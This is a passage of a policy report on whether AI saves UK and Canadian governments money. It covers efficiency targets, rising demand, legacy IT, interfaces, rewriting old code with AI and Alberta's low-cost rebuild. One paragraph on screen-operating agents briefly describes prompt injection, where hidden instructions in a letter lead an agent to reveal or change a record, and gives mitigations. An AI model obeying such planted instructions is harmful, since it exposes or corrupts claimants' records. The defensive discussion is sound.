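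The plans don't show how much of the savings depends on AI. Several departments mention it, but usually alongside other changes. The Home Office expects £380 million from "structure and workforce changes", which include AI, automation, removing duplicate work and controls on recruitment. The Ministry of Justice is more specific and expects £121 million from digital reform, but not all of that is from AI. DSIT judged the digital and AI plans deliverable as a whole, provided that departments kept investing in the underlying systems.

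Early results suggest that technology accounts for a small share of government efficiencies. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies in 2025–26, of which HM Treasury lists £366 million, or 4%, under technology and digital transformation. Some automation probably appears under other headings, such as service redesign. The National Audit Office has not audited the figures.

The IFS considers the £14 billion plan ambitious. If departments deliver it, providing the same level of public services will cost 2.3% less by 2028–29 than it otherwise would. Between 1997 and 2019, services tended to become more expensive to provide. The plan implies that the same staff, equipment and supplies will produce 1% more each year, compared with an average of 0.2% over that period. The IFS thinks AI may help but that its benefits "remain uncertain", and it points out that previous governments also promised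 to digitise services and sell off offices. The 2021 Spending Review also set a 5% efficiency target.

### Canada's cuts and its AI fund

Canada put AI spending and staff cuts in the same budget. The November 2026 budget provides $1 billion (Canadian) over five years to a Government Transformation Fund for IT projects to improve services and make the public service more productive. The government also said it was "on track" to make the public service 10% smaller by 2029, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Readers could easily conclude that AI will replace the people who leave.

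The dates don't support that. Pringle's *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs* (2026) reports that the federal workforce fell from 357,965 in March 2025 to 345,282 in March 2026, a drop of 3.5%. If March 2025 is the starting point, more than a third of a 10% cut had happened before the government announced the fund.

The amounts don't support it either. *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts* (Macdonald, 2026) puts the total cuts to departments at $54 billion over four years. To cover them, each dollar in the fund would have to save more than $50. Macdonald writes for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the cuts, but the conclusion would hold even if the total were much smaller.

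The government's case for AI is mostly about better services. In September it launched Digital Transformation Canada, which will lead AI adoption, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) promised faster, more secure and more reliable services. The cuts would go ahead even if AI saved nothing, but AI could affect how much services suffer. The main federal union, in AFPC's *Budget 2026* (2026), objects that the government is eliminating the posts it needs to keep its promises.

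### When better service is the return

A government can benefit from saved time without spending less. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to appraising public spending, defines value for money by a proposal's effects on people in the UK, including their health, security and wellbeing, and on the public finances. A tool that halves the wait for a disability benefit could be worth buying even if it saved no money.

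The Government Digital Service recommends valuing shorter waits with a simple formula:

*benefit = daily value of having the service × days of waiting saved*

If 100,000 people a year get a licence ten days sooner and each day is worth £3 to each of them, the benefit is £3 million a year. The £3 is hard to estimate. For a driving licence, an analyst could look at what people earn in jobs that require one, but peace of mind before a holiday has no obvious price. The *Green Book* tells analysts to reduce their estimates of benefits to allow for optimism. This adjustment matters most for values like these, because analysts can't check them against actual payments.

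Occasionally a service gets both kinds of benefit. According to GDS, an AI system at the charity Citizens Advice Scotland cut an annual cost from £500,000 to less than £30,000 and waits from 24 hours to under a minute. The charity also moved advisers from its contact centre to front-line work.

The IFS notes, however, that higher public sector productivity raises GDP, because public services are part of the economy, but brings in little extra tax revenue in the short run. A more productive company earns more and pays more tax, but a hospital that treats more patients with the same budget has no extra income to tax. The case for spending on better services therefore has to rest on the value of the services themselves, and ministers weaken it when they describe the benefit as a saving.

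### More cases

When something becomes easier to use, people tend to use it more. Suppose an office handles 100,000 cases a year at £10 each, and AI reduces the cost to £7. If the number of cases stays the same, the office saves £300,000. If the number of cases rises by 20%, the saving falls to £160,000. With 43% more cases, the office spends about as much as it did before.

If AI cuts the cost of each case by a share *s*, the whole saving disappears once the number of cases rises by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). A saving of 5.9%, equivalent to 26 minutes a day, disappears once the number of cases rises by just over 6%.

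There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in government. Calls to Telford and Wrekin, an English council, fell by 35% after it introduced an AI chatbot, according to the Government Digital Service. But 32% of queries now arrive outside normal working hours. Some of those people would otherwise have phoned the next morning, and some might not have asked at all. To find out how many are in each group, the council would have to count queries through every channel before and after the change.

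AI can also increase demand because the public uses it too. Someone who would never have written a four-page appeal against a parking fine can now ask a chatbot to draft one in a minute. If officials have to read it, the council pays for their extra time.

Extra cases can mean that a policy is working better, for example when a simpler form leads more poor pensioners to claim a benefit they are entitled to. But the department then pays more in benefits as well as handling more claims, and the extra benefits could easily cost far more than AI saves on administration. A good estimate of savings would include a forecast of demand, with a separate figure for each reason it might rise.

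### Cutting the budget first

Departments have to cut their administration budgets by 16% in real terms by 2029–30, whether or not AI saves them any time. Staff account for 79% of this spending. The IFS calculates that the number of administrative staff will have to fall by 18% if pay rises in line with official forecasts.

If AI saved each user 26 minutes a day, as in the Copilot trial, 80% of staff used it, and managers turned half the saved time into staff reductions, departments could do without 2.3% of these staff. That is about an eighth of the reduction they need. Turning all the saved time into staff reductions would provide about a quarter. More capable tools could save more, but departments already have to plan how to achieve the rest of the reduction.

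If the savings don't arrive, a department with a smaller budget has to do less, for example by answering letters later, not checking some claims or postponing maintenance. Its spending still falls as planned, but this isn't an efficiency by the Treasury's definition. The framework warns that when planned savings are already in a budget, a shortfall could push the department over its spending limit. The IFS adds that cuts to central IT or purchasing teams could hold back front-line services, which cost far more than administration. It estimates that protecting all public services would cost the government an extra £9 billion in 2028–29 if departments deliver half the planned productivity gains, and £18 billion if productivity doesn't improve at all.

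There is a respectable argument for cutting budgets first, because managers rarely volunteer to give up posts, and without budget pressure the time saved may not reduce spending. The Institute for Government supports targets for administration budgets, which it prefers to caps on staff numbers because targets let managers decide where to save. But it has doubts about how far the government can go. *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026), its comment on the chancellor's plans after the October 2026 Budget, argues that ambitious announcements need to be backed up.

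A modest, predictable cut encourages managers to look for savings, but a cut several times larger than any measured saving mostly forces them to drop work. The Treasury could maintain the incentive and reduce that risk by tying AI-related cuts to its own progress scale. It would agree in advance what share of any time saved a department must give up, then cut the budget accordingly in the year after the department has measured the saving. Departments would need to be able to keep some of what they save, or they would stop looking for savings.

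## How old systems reduce what AI can save

In the Copilot trials, the software could already open the documents it needed, but much government work happens outside office programs. A caseworker who handles benefit claims or tax disputes spends the day moving between databases, some of them decades old. An AI tool may draft a letter in seconds but be unable to look up the claim or record the decision, so the saving depends on the old systems as well as on the AI.

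### One claim, four systems

In an invented example, a woman who receives a means-tested benefit writes to her benefits office to say that she has started a part-time job and moved house. The office keeps scanned letters in a document store, her claim in a 1980s mainframe database and her payments in a separate system. It gets her earnings from the tax authority. A caseworker has to read the letter, check the earnings, update the claim, recalculate the payment and reply. The office buys an AI tool to help.

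The tool needs the letter and the history of the claim. Scanned handwriting was a serious obstacle a few years ago, but current models can mostly read it. The history is harder to use because old databases often store facts as short codes to save space. The record might show only that the claim moved to status 7K in 2011. Staff who have worked there for twenty years know what 7K means, but if nobody wrote it down, the tool can't reliably interpret the code.

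Next, the tool has to find all the records that belong to her. The claim is filed under her National Insurance number, the letters under a reference number from her original application, and the earnings data under her married name. A caseworker connects these records by looking at the screens. Software can match people on name and date of birth, but it will occasionally join the records of two different people, and one of them may then lose money.

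Some of the data will be missing or wrong. For example, another caseworker may have entered the claimant's previous change of address in the payment system but not in the claim. The AI tool can write a clear and faithful summary of an incorrect record, and the caseworker may trust that summary more than the messy screens it draws on.

The mainframe also saves up the day's changes and applies them together overnight, which is known as batch updating. If the caseworker enters the new earnings at 10 a.m., the tool still finds the old figure at 3 p.m. A person knows to wait until the next day, but an AI agent that checks its work could conclude that the update failed and enter the change again.

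The tool can't enter anything in this office because the mainframe was built for people typing at terminals and has no interface that lets other software write to it. The tool calculates the correct new payment, and the caseworker types it into two systems by hand.

Permissions are another problem, because the old system gives each user access to every claim or to none. The tool needs only one woman's address and earnings, but a login that opened her record would also open the records of people hiding from violent partners, so a careful security officer would refuse to issue it.

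Finally, if she appeals, the office must be able to explain how it reached its decision. The mainframe's log records that user 4471 changed field 12 at 10.04, but not what the tool read, what it suggested or whether the caseworker altered the suggestion.

Some of these problems each affect only a minority of cases, but together they affect more. If reading, matching, data quality and timing each go wrong in 5% of cases, and the failures are unrelated, 19% of cases will have at least one of them. Staff then have to spend time finding those cases.

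### The 100-minute case

Suppose the claim takes 100 minutes of staff time. Staff spend 40 minutes reading the papers and drafting the decision and reply, 35 minutes re-keying information between systems, and 25 minutes on questions that need judgement. The office considers an AI tool that would halve the reading and drafting time and an interface that would remove 25 minutes of re-keying.

| Part of the work | Now | With AI | With AI and an interface |
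| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and drafting | 40 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Re-keying | 35 min | 35 min | 10 min |
| Judgement | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| **Total** | **100 min** | **80 min** | **55 min** |
| **Saving** | | **20 min** | **45 min** |

The method behind the £6.3 billion estimate for the civil service could greatly overstate the office's saving. A language model would probably give re-keying a high exposure score, because copying data is easy for software. If reading, drafting and re-keying all scored 0.7 or more, the method would count 75 minutes as saved, but without an interface the office would save only 20 minutes.

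Better AI would be of limited help, because even a model that did all the reading and drafting instantly would leave an hour of work, more than half of it re-keying.

AI accounts for only 20 of the 45 minutes saved. The other 25 come from ordinary integration, and the office would save them without AI. A department that counts all 45 in the business case for an AI tool claims more than twice what the tool saves.

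The saving is harder to divide when each investment makes the other more useful. If the interface also let the tool fetch the claim history automatically, reading and drafting might take 15 minutes instead of 20, and the extra five minutes saved would depend on both investments. To account for this, the department can estimate the saving from AI alone, from the interface alone and from the two together before it buys either. Here, the estimates would be 20, 25 and 50 minutes.

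It helps to estimate the savings from the two investments separately because they suit different offices. If the office handles 100,000 of these cases a year and staff time costs £25 an hour, the AI tool saves time worth about £830,000 a year and the interface saves about another £1 million. For a rarer kind of claim, with 5,000 cases a year, the same interface would save only about £50,000 a year and probably wouldn't be worth building.

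Saving staff time may also do little to shorten people's waits. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, in which AI flagged abnormal scans for radiologists to read first. Median reporting time fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. The researchers had left the rest of the process unchanged. The trial wasn't about old computers, but something similar would happen in the benefits office if a letter drafted in the morning had to wait for the overnight update and then for a manager's approval. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that speeding up separate steps does not automatically increase the amount of work completed, especially when the work needs approvals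 or human judgement.

### Ways round an old system

A department that can't wait for a new system has three ways to work with the old one, which the table compares with replacement. The entries are rough tendencies, and a badly designed interface can cost more than replacing a small system.

| Method | Cost | Time to set up | Fragility | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the data out | Low to medium | Weeks to months | Copies go out of date and can fail when the old format changes | Creates a second store of personal data to protect |
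| Add an interface layer | Medium | Months to a year or more | Fairly stable, but still relies on the old system | Can limit and log each request, but gives attackers another way in |
| Use software that operates the old screens | Low at first, with continuing upkeep | Days to months | Scripts break when screens change; AI agents adapt better but make less predictable mistakes | Needs a login, often with a person's full access |
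| Replace the system | High | Years | Risky during the changeover | Potentially the best, if designers include fine access rules and proper logs |

Copying is often the quickest way to give an AI tool data. But the data flows only one way, so the caseworker in the example would still spend 35 minutes re-keying. Copying can also waste a lot of money if nobody has decided what the data is for. Laura Gilbert, who set up the government's Incubator for AI, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had seen roughly £250 million spent on data infrastructure programmes in four years, and that much of it had produced little value. At the same hearing, Richard Pope, GOV.UK's first product manager, counted five data exchange initiatives from the centre of government in ten years. He thought such systems take decades to produce benefits, and that the government should choose one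 and stick to it.

An interface layer is modern software that sits in front of the old system and translates requests into commands the old system accepts. At the benefits office, it could let the tool see one woman's earnings and nobody else's, and keep a log of every request, even though the mainframe can do neither. Other tools can use the same interface, which spreads the cost. But it can't correct a wrong address, and if the mainframe applies changes only at night, the tool still has to wait. The National Audit Office advises audit committees to ask whether the interfaces between old and modern systems are secure.

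Software that operates the old screens is usually the fastest way to get information back into a system that has no interface. Departments have long used *robotic process automation*, in which a script clicks and types where a person would. This works well until the screen layout changes. An AI agent can work out where to type from what is on the screen, so it can cope with a changed layout and with cases a script doesn't cover. In the 100-minute case, an agent could do some of the re-keying without any new interface. The department would probably call that an AI saving, although an interface could do the same job more simply and reliably.

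The agent has the permissions of whatever login it uses. This is dangerous if it also reads letters from the public, because somebody could hide instructions in a letter to make the agent reveal or change a record (*prompt injection*). A department can reduce the risk by giving the agent its own restricted account and requiring a person to approve each change, but the old system may not support restricted accounts, and approvals use some of the time the agent saves. An agent working through the screens may be a sensible stopgap for a system that will close in a year or two, but a direct software interface is usually the better investment if the system will run for another decade.

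Replacing old systems deals with the causes, but it can cost as much as many years of the savings. Gilbert suggested that the government's digital centre build new systems alongside the old ones, move the work across when the new ones are ready, and reuse them in several departments. She thought this would require skilled engineers, large investment and a budget that is not cut the following year. Moving to a shared system can also cause integration problems. In *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits*, Horton (2026) reports that auditors found such problems in the government's plan to put departments' back-office work on shared platforms.

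AI may change this comparison by making replacement cheaper. The National Audit Office lists translating obsolete code into supported versions as one use of AI coding assistants. That would help with the mainframe's programs, but officials would still need to find out what 7K means, clean up the addresses and decide which old rules to keep.

Workarounds add costs that a business case can easily miss. The Public Accounts Committee's September 2023 report on digital transformation found that services with modern websites on top of old systems were expensive to run because of inefficiencies "baked-in" by working around those systems and their data. If an AI tool makes one of these services bearable for staff, the department may feel less pressure to fix it.

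### What MPs and auditors found

The first conclusion in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) was that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk. DSIT had told the committee that government data was too often of poor quality and locked in out-of-date systems. The committee also found few examples of departments using AI successfully on a large scale.

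Its main numerical evidence was a National Audit Office survey, published in March 2024, in which 62% of 87 government bodies said that access to good-quality data was a barrier to using AI. Even more, 70%, had difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills. Only 37% had deployed any AI, so many of the others were presumably predicting obstacles they had not yet met. The survey is good evidence that officials considered data a widespread problem, but it didn't measure how much time or money the problem wasted.

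The committee asked DSIT to find a way of calculating what it costs to fix old technology and what it costs to leave it alone. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government accepted this and every other recommendation in the report, and set itself a deadline of January 2026. By December 2025 it had moved the deadline to June 2026, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding earmarked for cyber and legacy* (2025). DSIT's top official blamed the "scale and complexity of the work". The government had also promised a wider digital roadmap by October 2025, explaining how it would deal with poor data and barriers to sharing it, but had not published it by early December.

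A department with a good interface may still refuse to share records because it isn't sure the law allows it or because it would be blamed for a leak. Some of the information that would make the benefits case faster would therefore remain unavailable even with new software. The think tank Reform, now called Re:State, told the committee that officials were too averse to risk, while Suresh Renukappa and other academics stressed public concern about private companies using sensitive data to develop AI.

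By May 2026 the National Audit Office was warning that government data is frequently incomplete, inconsistent and difficult to share, and that manual workarounds are still common. It called overestimating the readiness of data "a recurring cause of failure". It also advised that moving from a pilot to full use often exposes deep technical problems. A pilot can easily hide these problems because staff can tidy the records and type in the results by hand for 50 cases, which isn't possible for 50,000.

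The UK watchdog's separate assessment of the government's finance profession found that outdated systems and poor cost data also make potential savings harder to track (Global Government Forum, *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams*).

### Chest scans, case law and benefit letters

Systems slowed down an NHS project to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. NHS England launched the programme in 2023 for 66 hospital trusts, organised in 12 regional networks. A team led by University College London followed the early stages. Innovation News Network's *NHS struggling with implementing AI in healthcare, UCL study finds* reports that contracting ran four to ten months late. By June 2025, 18 months after the original target, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the AI in clinical practice.

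Each trust had to connect the software to its radiology information system, which manages appointments and reports, and to its scan archive. These systems differed between trusts, so staff often had to repeat the integration at each site, according to *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress*. One network had already standardised its systems, so it could develop the rules for ordering radiologists' worklists once and share them, and its rollout went more smoothly.

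The comparison is useful because the networks took part in the same programme at the same time. But a single network is weak evidence, and the late contracts had little to do with the trusts' computers. The problems also came more from differences between systems than from their age, since two hospitals with modern archives can still need separate integration work.

In the networks the researchers studied, radiologists and other staff finished their own assessment of a scan before looking at the AI's. This is a sensible safeguard, but it adds a step to reading each scan. The hospitals may diagnose patients more accurately and deal with urgent cases sooner, but a better connection to the archive won't by itself reduce the time staff spend reading scans.

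Sometimes the data needs work before an AI tool can be built. Horton (2026), in *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity for AI*, describes a project to find out how legislation and court judgments could be prepared for use by AI. The project finished its first research phase in April 2026 and moved on to building prototypes. The Government Digital Service advised other public bodies to concentrate on data quality, governance and skills before investing in AI. Thirty years of notes on a benefit claim will probably need far more preparation than legislation and judgments, which are public documents that people have written and edited with care.

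AI projects can fail for reasons other than old systems. The Independent reported that the Department for Work and Pensions shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One of them, Aigent, summarised evidence for decision letters about a disability benefit, which is close to the reading and drafting in the 100-minute case. A department might drop a prototype because the systems behind it are unsuitable, because it makes too many mistakes, or because something better has come along. We can't tell which of these reasons applied to Aigent just from the fact that it was shelved.

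Gilbert gave the committee an example in which staff were the obstacle. The prime minister, the secretary of state and the senior official in charge all wanted to introduce one of the incubator's tools, and it got through its pilot and evaluation. But the department never adopted it because its own digital and data team didn't want it.

### Gains that need no legacy work

In the 100-minute case, the 20 minutes saved on reading and drafting could be one of Gilbert's easy gains rather than part of her long tail. If the caseworker can give the tool the letter and the relevant papers, and check what it writes, the office doesn't have to change the mainframe. The office could start saving those 20 minutes, almost half of the full 45, within weeks.

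One of her examples was Caddy, a stand-alone AI tool that the incubator built with Citizens Advice to help advisers answer questions. Gilbert said that case resolutions had risen by about 60%. She was describing her own team's work, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing, but Caddy clearly worked without anyone replacing an old government system first. The Copilot trials also support her view, because any time users saved came without changes to the databases behind their work.

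The Department for Work and Pensions also kept at least one AI system while it dropped others. Whitemail, which scans letters from claimants, was still in use when the blog post *DWP AI* discussed the abandoned prototypes. Sorting post is a good place for an office with old systems to start using AI, because the letters come from outside and software can help staff decide which to read first without changing anybody's claim.

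In deployments like these, a person can link the tool to the old systems, because the tool only takes in and returns text and somebody else decides what to do with it. How much a department can save this way depends on how its staff spend their time. The table below applies the earlier assumptions to three invented offices: AI halves the reading and drafting time, and an interface removes five sevenths of the re-keying.

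| Office | Reading and drafting | Re-keying | Judgement | Saved by AI alone | Added by an interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy advice | 70 min | 5 min | 25 min | 35 min | 4 min |
| Benefit claims | 40 min | 35 min | 25 min | 20 min | 25 min |
| Payment corrections | 20 min | 55 min | 25 min | 10 min | 39 min |

The policy office should buy the AI tool without the interface. In the payments office, AI without integration saves only a tenth of the time. A department that extrapolated from the policy office would expect a saving three and a half times as large. Trials that recruit mainly head office staff could lead to this overestimate.

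So departments can get some benefit from AI before they fix their old systems. When an MP asked Pope whether the government should sort out the basics first, he replied that it has to improve neglected technology and deliver value to the public at the same time. He also disliked the word "legacy", because it lets people treat a system they have failed to maintain as something they merely inherited.

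Starting with the easy gains can also help a department decide what to fix next. Once AI has cut the benefits case to 80 minutes, re-keying takes up 44% of that time. The office can time that work, count the cases, and then compare the cost of an interface with the hours it would save.

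## Counting, funding and replacing old systems

The UK doesn't have a complete list of the government's old systems, which it needs to choose what to fix across departments. DSIT estimated that legacy systems made up 28% of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. In police forces and NHS trusts, the share ranged from 10% to 60–70%. The Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice classify and track their old systems, but most public bodies have no comprehensive register.

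The percentage of systems that are legacy is an awkward measure because it gives a small licensing database the same weight as the computer that pays the state pension. A department could improve its percentage by switching off fifty forgotten applications without touching the pension computer. People also misquote the figure. In an answer to MPs in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), DSIT minister Ian Murray said that 28% of "public sector systems" were legacy, but the estimate covered only central government.

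The worst legacy systems are much easier to count than the cost of legacy IT is to estimate. In early 2025 central government had 72 systems in its highest risk category, and 21 of them had no money for repairs. One estimate puts legacy spending at £1.2 billion in one year, less than 5% of the £26 billion that the public sector spends on digital technology. Without a register of legacy systems, nobody can check which contracts, repairs and staff that estimate should include.

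The wider August 2026 definition could also raise the count even if no system gets worse. One NHS trust alone identified 371 legacy systems, according to City AM, five times the number in central government's highest risk category.

In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how much of its legacy technology the government had fixed or switched off since January. Baroness Lloyd, a DSIT minister, couldn't say. She said DSIT had suspended its reporting scheme in 2025 because of the burden on departments. GDS had planned to publish a new way of collecting the data in June 2026. It later moved the date to autumn because the team responsible had not been fully in place, according to its roadmap page, *Understanding our digital systems*.

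### Ranking systems by risk or by waste

The Public Accounts Committee wanted DSIT to identify within six months which old systems it should investigate first. DSIT rejected the deadline, but in February 2026 Emran Mian, its top civil servant, sent the committee a list in confidence. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of his covering letter, explains the scoring. Each system scored from 1 to 6 on each of the seven criteria then in use. Mian warned that the scores measured how bad a system's condition was, not how much depended on it, so the committee shouldn't treat the list as a ranking of the government's riskiest systems.

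In April the committee replied that DSIT already had enough information to set priorities, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). It gave cyber security and the government's capacity to develop AI as reasons not to wait. Mian disagreed in May, writing that the data dated from 2024, had not been updated to show repairs or further decay, and left out the NHS, the police and councils (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). More importantly for savings, he wrote that severity "does not reliably indicate where inefficiencies" such as manual workarounds are greatest.

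In an invented example, a department has an old mainframe that hardly anyone can maintain, but it runs overnight and few staff use it. The department also has a modern, secure case system with no interface to other systems, so 400 people each spend half an hour a day re-keying data from it. At £25 an hour over 220 days, that time is worth £1.1 million a year.

| | Old mainframe | Modern case system |
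| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity score | High | Low |
| Staff time wasted each year | £0.03 million | £1.1 million |
| Expected loss from failures each year | £1 million | £0.05 million |
| Cost of the fix | £4 million | £0.5 million |
| Yearly benefit for each £1 spent | £0.26 | £2.30 |

The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. For the mainframe, it could be a 5% chance each year of a failure costing £20 million. A severity ranking puts the mainframe first. A department looking for savings would rank its systems by a different sum:

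*yearly benefit per £1 = (running costs saved + staff time saved + expected losses avoided) ÷ cost of the fix*

By that measure, the case system comes first by a wide margin, although it may not count as legacy. The department might still fix the mainframe first if a failure would stop people's benefits, because the £20 million doesn't include all the harm to those people.

Mian was right that the 2024 scores can't show where the savings are, but that was a weak reason to have no cross-government list. DSIT could have first given the committee a ranking by risk, then asked departments how many people re-key data from each of the worst systems. Instead, it chose to collect departments' own priorities through its regular reviews of their digital plans.

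GAO, the American auditor, worked around a similar lack of data by having each of 24 agencies nominate three systems. For the 2025 list, it added two security attributes to the scoring, including whether a system had weaknesses that only modernisation could remove. The method is workable but crude, because a huge department nominates the same number of systems as a small agency. GAO thinks there are probably more systems that need attention.

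Some departments have set their own priorities. The environment department, Defra, developed a "benefits framework" with GDS for choosing what to modernise (Trendall, 2025, *Defra strategy DG sets out priorities on tackling ageing IT*). Between 2022 and 2025, Defra spent £312 million on its old technology and migrated 137 applications. That is £2.3 million per application, although the money probably paid for other work too.

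### The American 80%

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80% goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. For 2025, the 24 agencies planned to spend $83 billion this way, or 79% of their total. This spending covers more than legacy systems, since it also includes security updates, support and running costs for systems installed last year. Nobody knows the legacy share, because the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, doesn't require them to report which investments are legacy.

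Spending a high share of the IT budget on operations can even be a good sign. DSIT wanted day-to-day funding to make up more of British central government's digital budget, because its share was less than half, compared with 78% in the peer group. The American and British categories aren't identical, but an agency that rented all its software and kept it up to date would also spend most of its IT budget on operations.

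The record on individual systems is better evidence of a problem. In 2019, GAO named the 10 critical systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025, agencies had finished three. They planned to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or longer, and the last had no completion date. Four of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had also appeared in the 2019 review.

GAO expects a plan to include milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had plans with all three elements. Homeland Security was due to finish first, in September 2026, followed by the Department of the Interior in August 2027 and the Environmental Protection Agency in December 2028. The Department of Agriculture's system isn't due for replacement until 2031, when it will be about 47 years old.

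Replacement can also go badly. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017 and put a commercial system into five medical centres, but the department stopped the rollout in April 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians. The department has since resumed the rollout, although GAO reported in March 2025 that users at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied. An estimate of savings from a new system should allow for the chance that staff will find it worse than the old one.

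### Keep, move, adapt, rebuild or retire

For any one system, a department has five choices, and it may combine them.

| Choice | What the department does | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | Pays for support and accepts the limits | The system is stable and few people use it, or it will close soon | Skills and spare parts get scarcer |
| Move | Runs the same software on newer machines or in the cloud | The hardware is the main risk | The old design and data stay the same |
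| Adapt | Adds an interface or replaces one part | Staff lose time at one or two known points | The old core still needs support |
| Rebuild | Writes or buys a replacement | The service will last and the old system blocks changes to it | High cost and a risky changeover |
| Retire | Switches it off, or merges its work into another system | Few people need it, or several systems do the same job | Somebody may rely on it without anyone knowing |

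According to GAO, American agencies weigh the risks of both keeping and replacing a system, how much their work depends on it, what each option costs and how well the system performs. The expected life of the service matters too. Suppose an old system costs £3 million a year, including wasted staff time, and a £10 million replacement would cost £1 million a year to run. The replacement would pay for itself in five years, or in ten if the project cost twice as much as planned. A department that expects ministers to abolish the service in four years should keep the old system in either case.

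Moving a system to the cloud is often the easiest option to get approved, and it can look like modernisation when little has changed. DSIT found that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, but in most cases they had copied the systems across with very little redesign. If the benefits mainframe in the previous section's example were copied this way, it would still update overnight and hold the unexplained code 7K. But moving a system may remove an urgent risk. According to *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*, Defra planned to move 19 critical applications to the cloud from March 2026, mainly for security and resilience.

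John Kenney, director of digital governance for the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, described two separate teams that deal with old systems. One assesses the risks of these systems across the government, while the other carries out a "path analysis" of a single priority service to recommend what to do about it. This is slower than applying one rule to every system, but the right choice for a system depends heavily on the service it supports.

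### Rewriting a system with AI

If the benefits office decided to rebuild its mainframe system with AI, the work would have seven steps:

1. Recover the rules. An AI model reads the old programs and explains what each one does, which files it uses and which other programs depend on it. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernisation stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. Anthropic sells the AI, but the argument is plausible, since many of the original programmers have retired.
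2. Document them. The model writes out the rules in ordinary language, and officials compare them with the law. The code might stop payments to anyone with status 7K, but it can't show whether Parliament intended that or a programmer made a mistake in 1987. Somebody with authority has to decide.
3. Generate tests. The team puts thousands of past cases through the old system and records the results, which the new system has to match. AI can write the tests quickly. The expected answers should come from the old system itself, because a model that has misread a rule could write the same error into both the program and its test.
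4. Translate. The model writes the new programs in a modern language. A close copy is easier to check but keeps the awkward design, while a redesign is harder to compare with the original.
5. Run the old and new systems side by side. Both process the same live cases, and staff investigate every difference. If the office makes 100,000 payments a month and 0.5% of them differ, staff have 500 to explain. Some rules apply only once a year, such as the annual increase in benefits, so a short trial could miss them.
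6. Move the data. AI can match fields and flag duplicates, but it can't always tell which of two addresses is correct.
7. Switch off the old system. Other systems that depend on it need new connections, staff need training, and the office has to keep some old records by law. Until the switch-off, it pays to run both systems.

The table gives invented durations for such a project, with the steps done one after another.

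| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recover the rules | 20 | 3 |
| Document and agree them | 12 | 8 |
| Generate tests | 10 | 2 |
| Translate | 30 | 4 |
| Run side by side | 13 | 13 |
| Move the data | 12 | 8 |
| Switch off | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **103** | **44** |

AI cuts the three steps that mostly involve code (recovering the rules, writing tests and translating) from 60 weeks to 9. That is an 85% reduction, but the whole project gets only 57% shorter. Even if AI did those three steps instantly, the project would still take 35 weeks. To make it 95% shorter, the office would also have to shorten the decisions, the side-by-side running and the changeover.

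In an early British pilot, DSIT and Defra used AI tools to repair old code and completed nine months of work in four weeks, Mian told the committee. Defra's teams then carried on without DSIT's help, which suggests that ordinary departments can learn to use the tools. Four more public bodies have started pilots. But the nine months is presumably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the tools, and DSIT did not say which steps the pilot covered, which makes the result less useful.

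In a separate British trial of AI in cyber defence, AI agents flagged possible security flaws far faster than people could confirm them, according to the government's account, *When AI leaves the lab*. Teams still had to put each real flaw through the normal repair process. A department that speeds up only coding could easily create a similar backlog for the officials who approve changes.

### Alberta's 95%

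The Canadian province of Alberta says its infrastructure ministry had one failing system for about 4,000 government properties and another for tracking more than 500 construction projects. Some employees spent all their time copying information between parts of the old software. Three attempts to replace the systems since 2016 had failed.

The province then asked for bids. The property system alone would have cost about $54 million (Canadian) over four years, according to the province's technology minister, Nate Glubish, in *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”* Officials cancelled the procurement, and in June 2025 a small team of public servants began building both systems with AI tools. Ten months later, 643 employees were using them and the team had spent $858,000. Glubish expects a total cost of $2.64 million, 95% less than $54 million.

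So the 95% saving compares a forecast with a bid, and the province hasn't paid either amount. At the team's spending rate of about $118,000 a month, the remaining $1.78 million would last another 15 months, taking the whole project to just over two years. Public Digital's *Seven years to an overnight success* describes a ten-month project at around 5% of the original cost, but the ten months is the time taken so far, while the 5% relies on the forecast cost of finishing. Accounts of the bid also differ. *Alberta wants to be a model for government AI* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports a quote of $52 million over three years and a cost of $2.5 million for the new system.

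The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Glubish says vague requirements make bids expensive, because suppliers have to allow for the uncertainty. A small in-house team that released working software every two weeks would have avoided some of that cost without any AI. His figures may also leave out the time of infrastructure ministry staff, more than 170 of whom attend progress meetings every two weeks. If each meeting lasts an hour, the meetings alone take about 4,400 staff hours a year.

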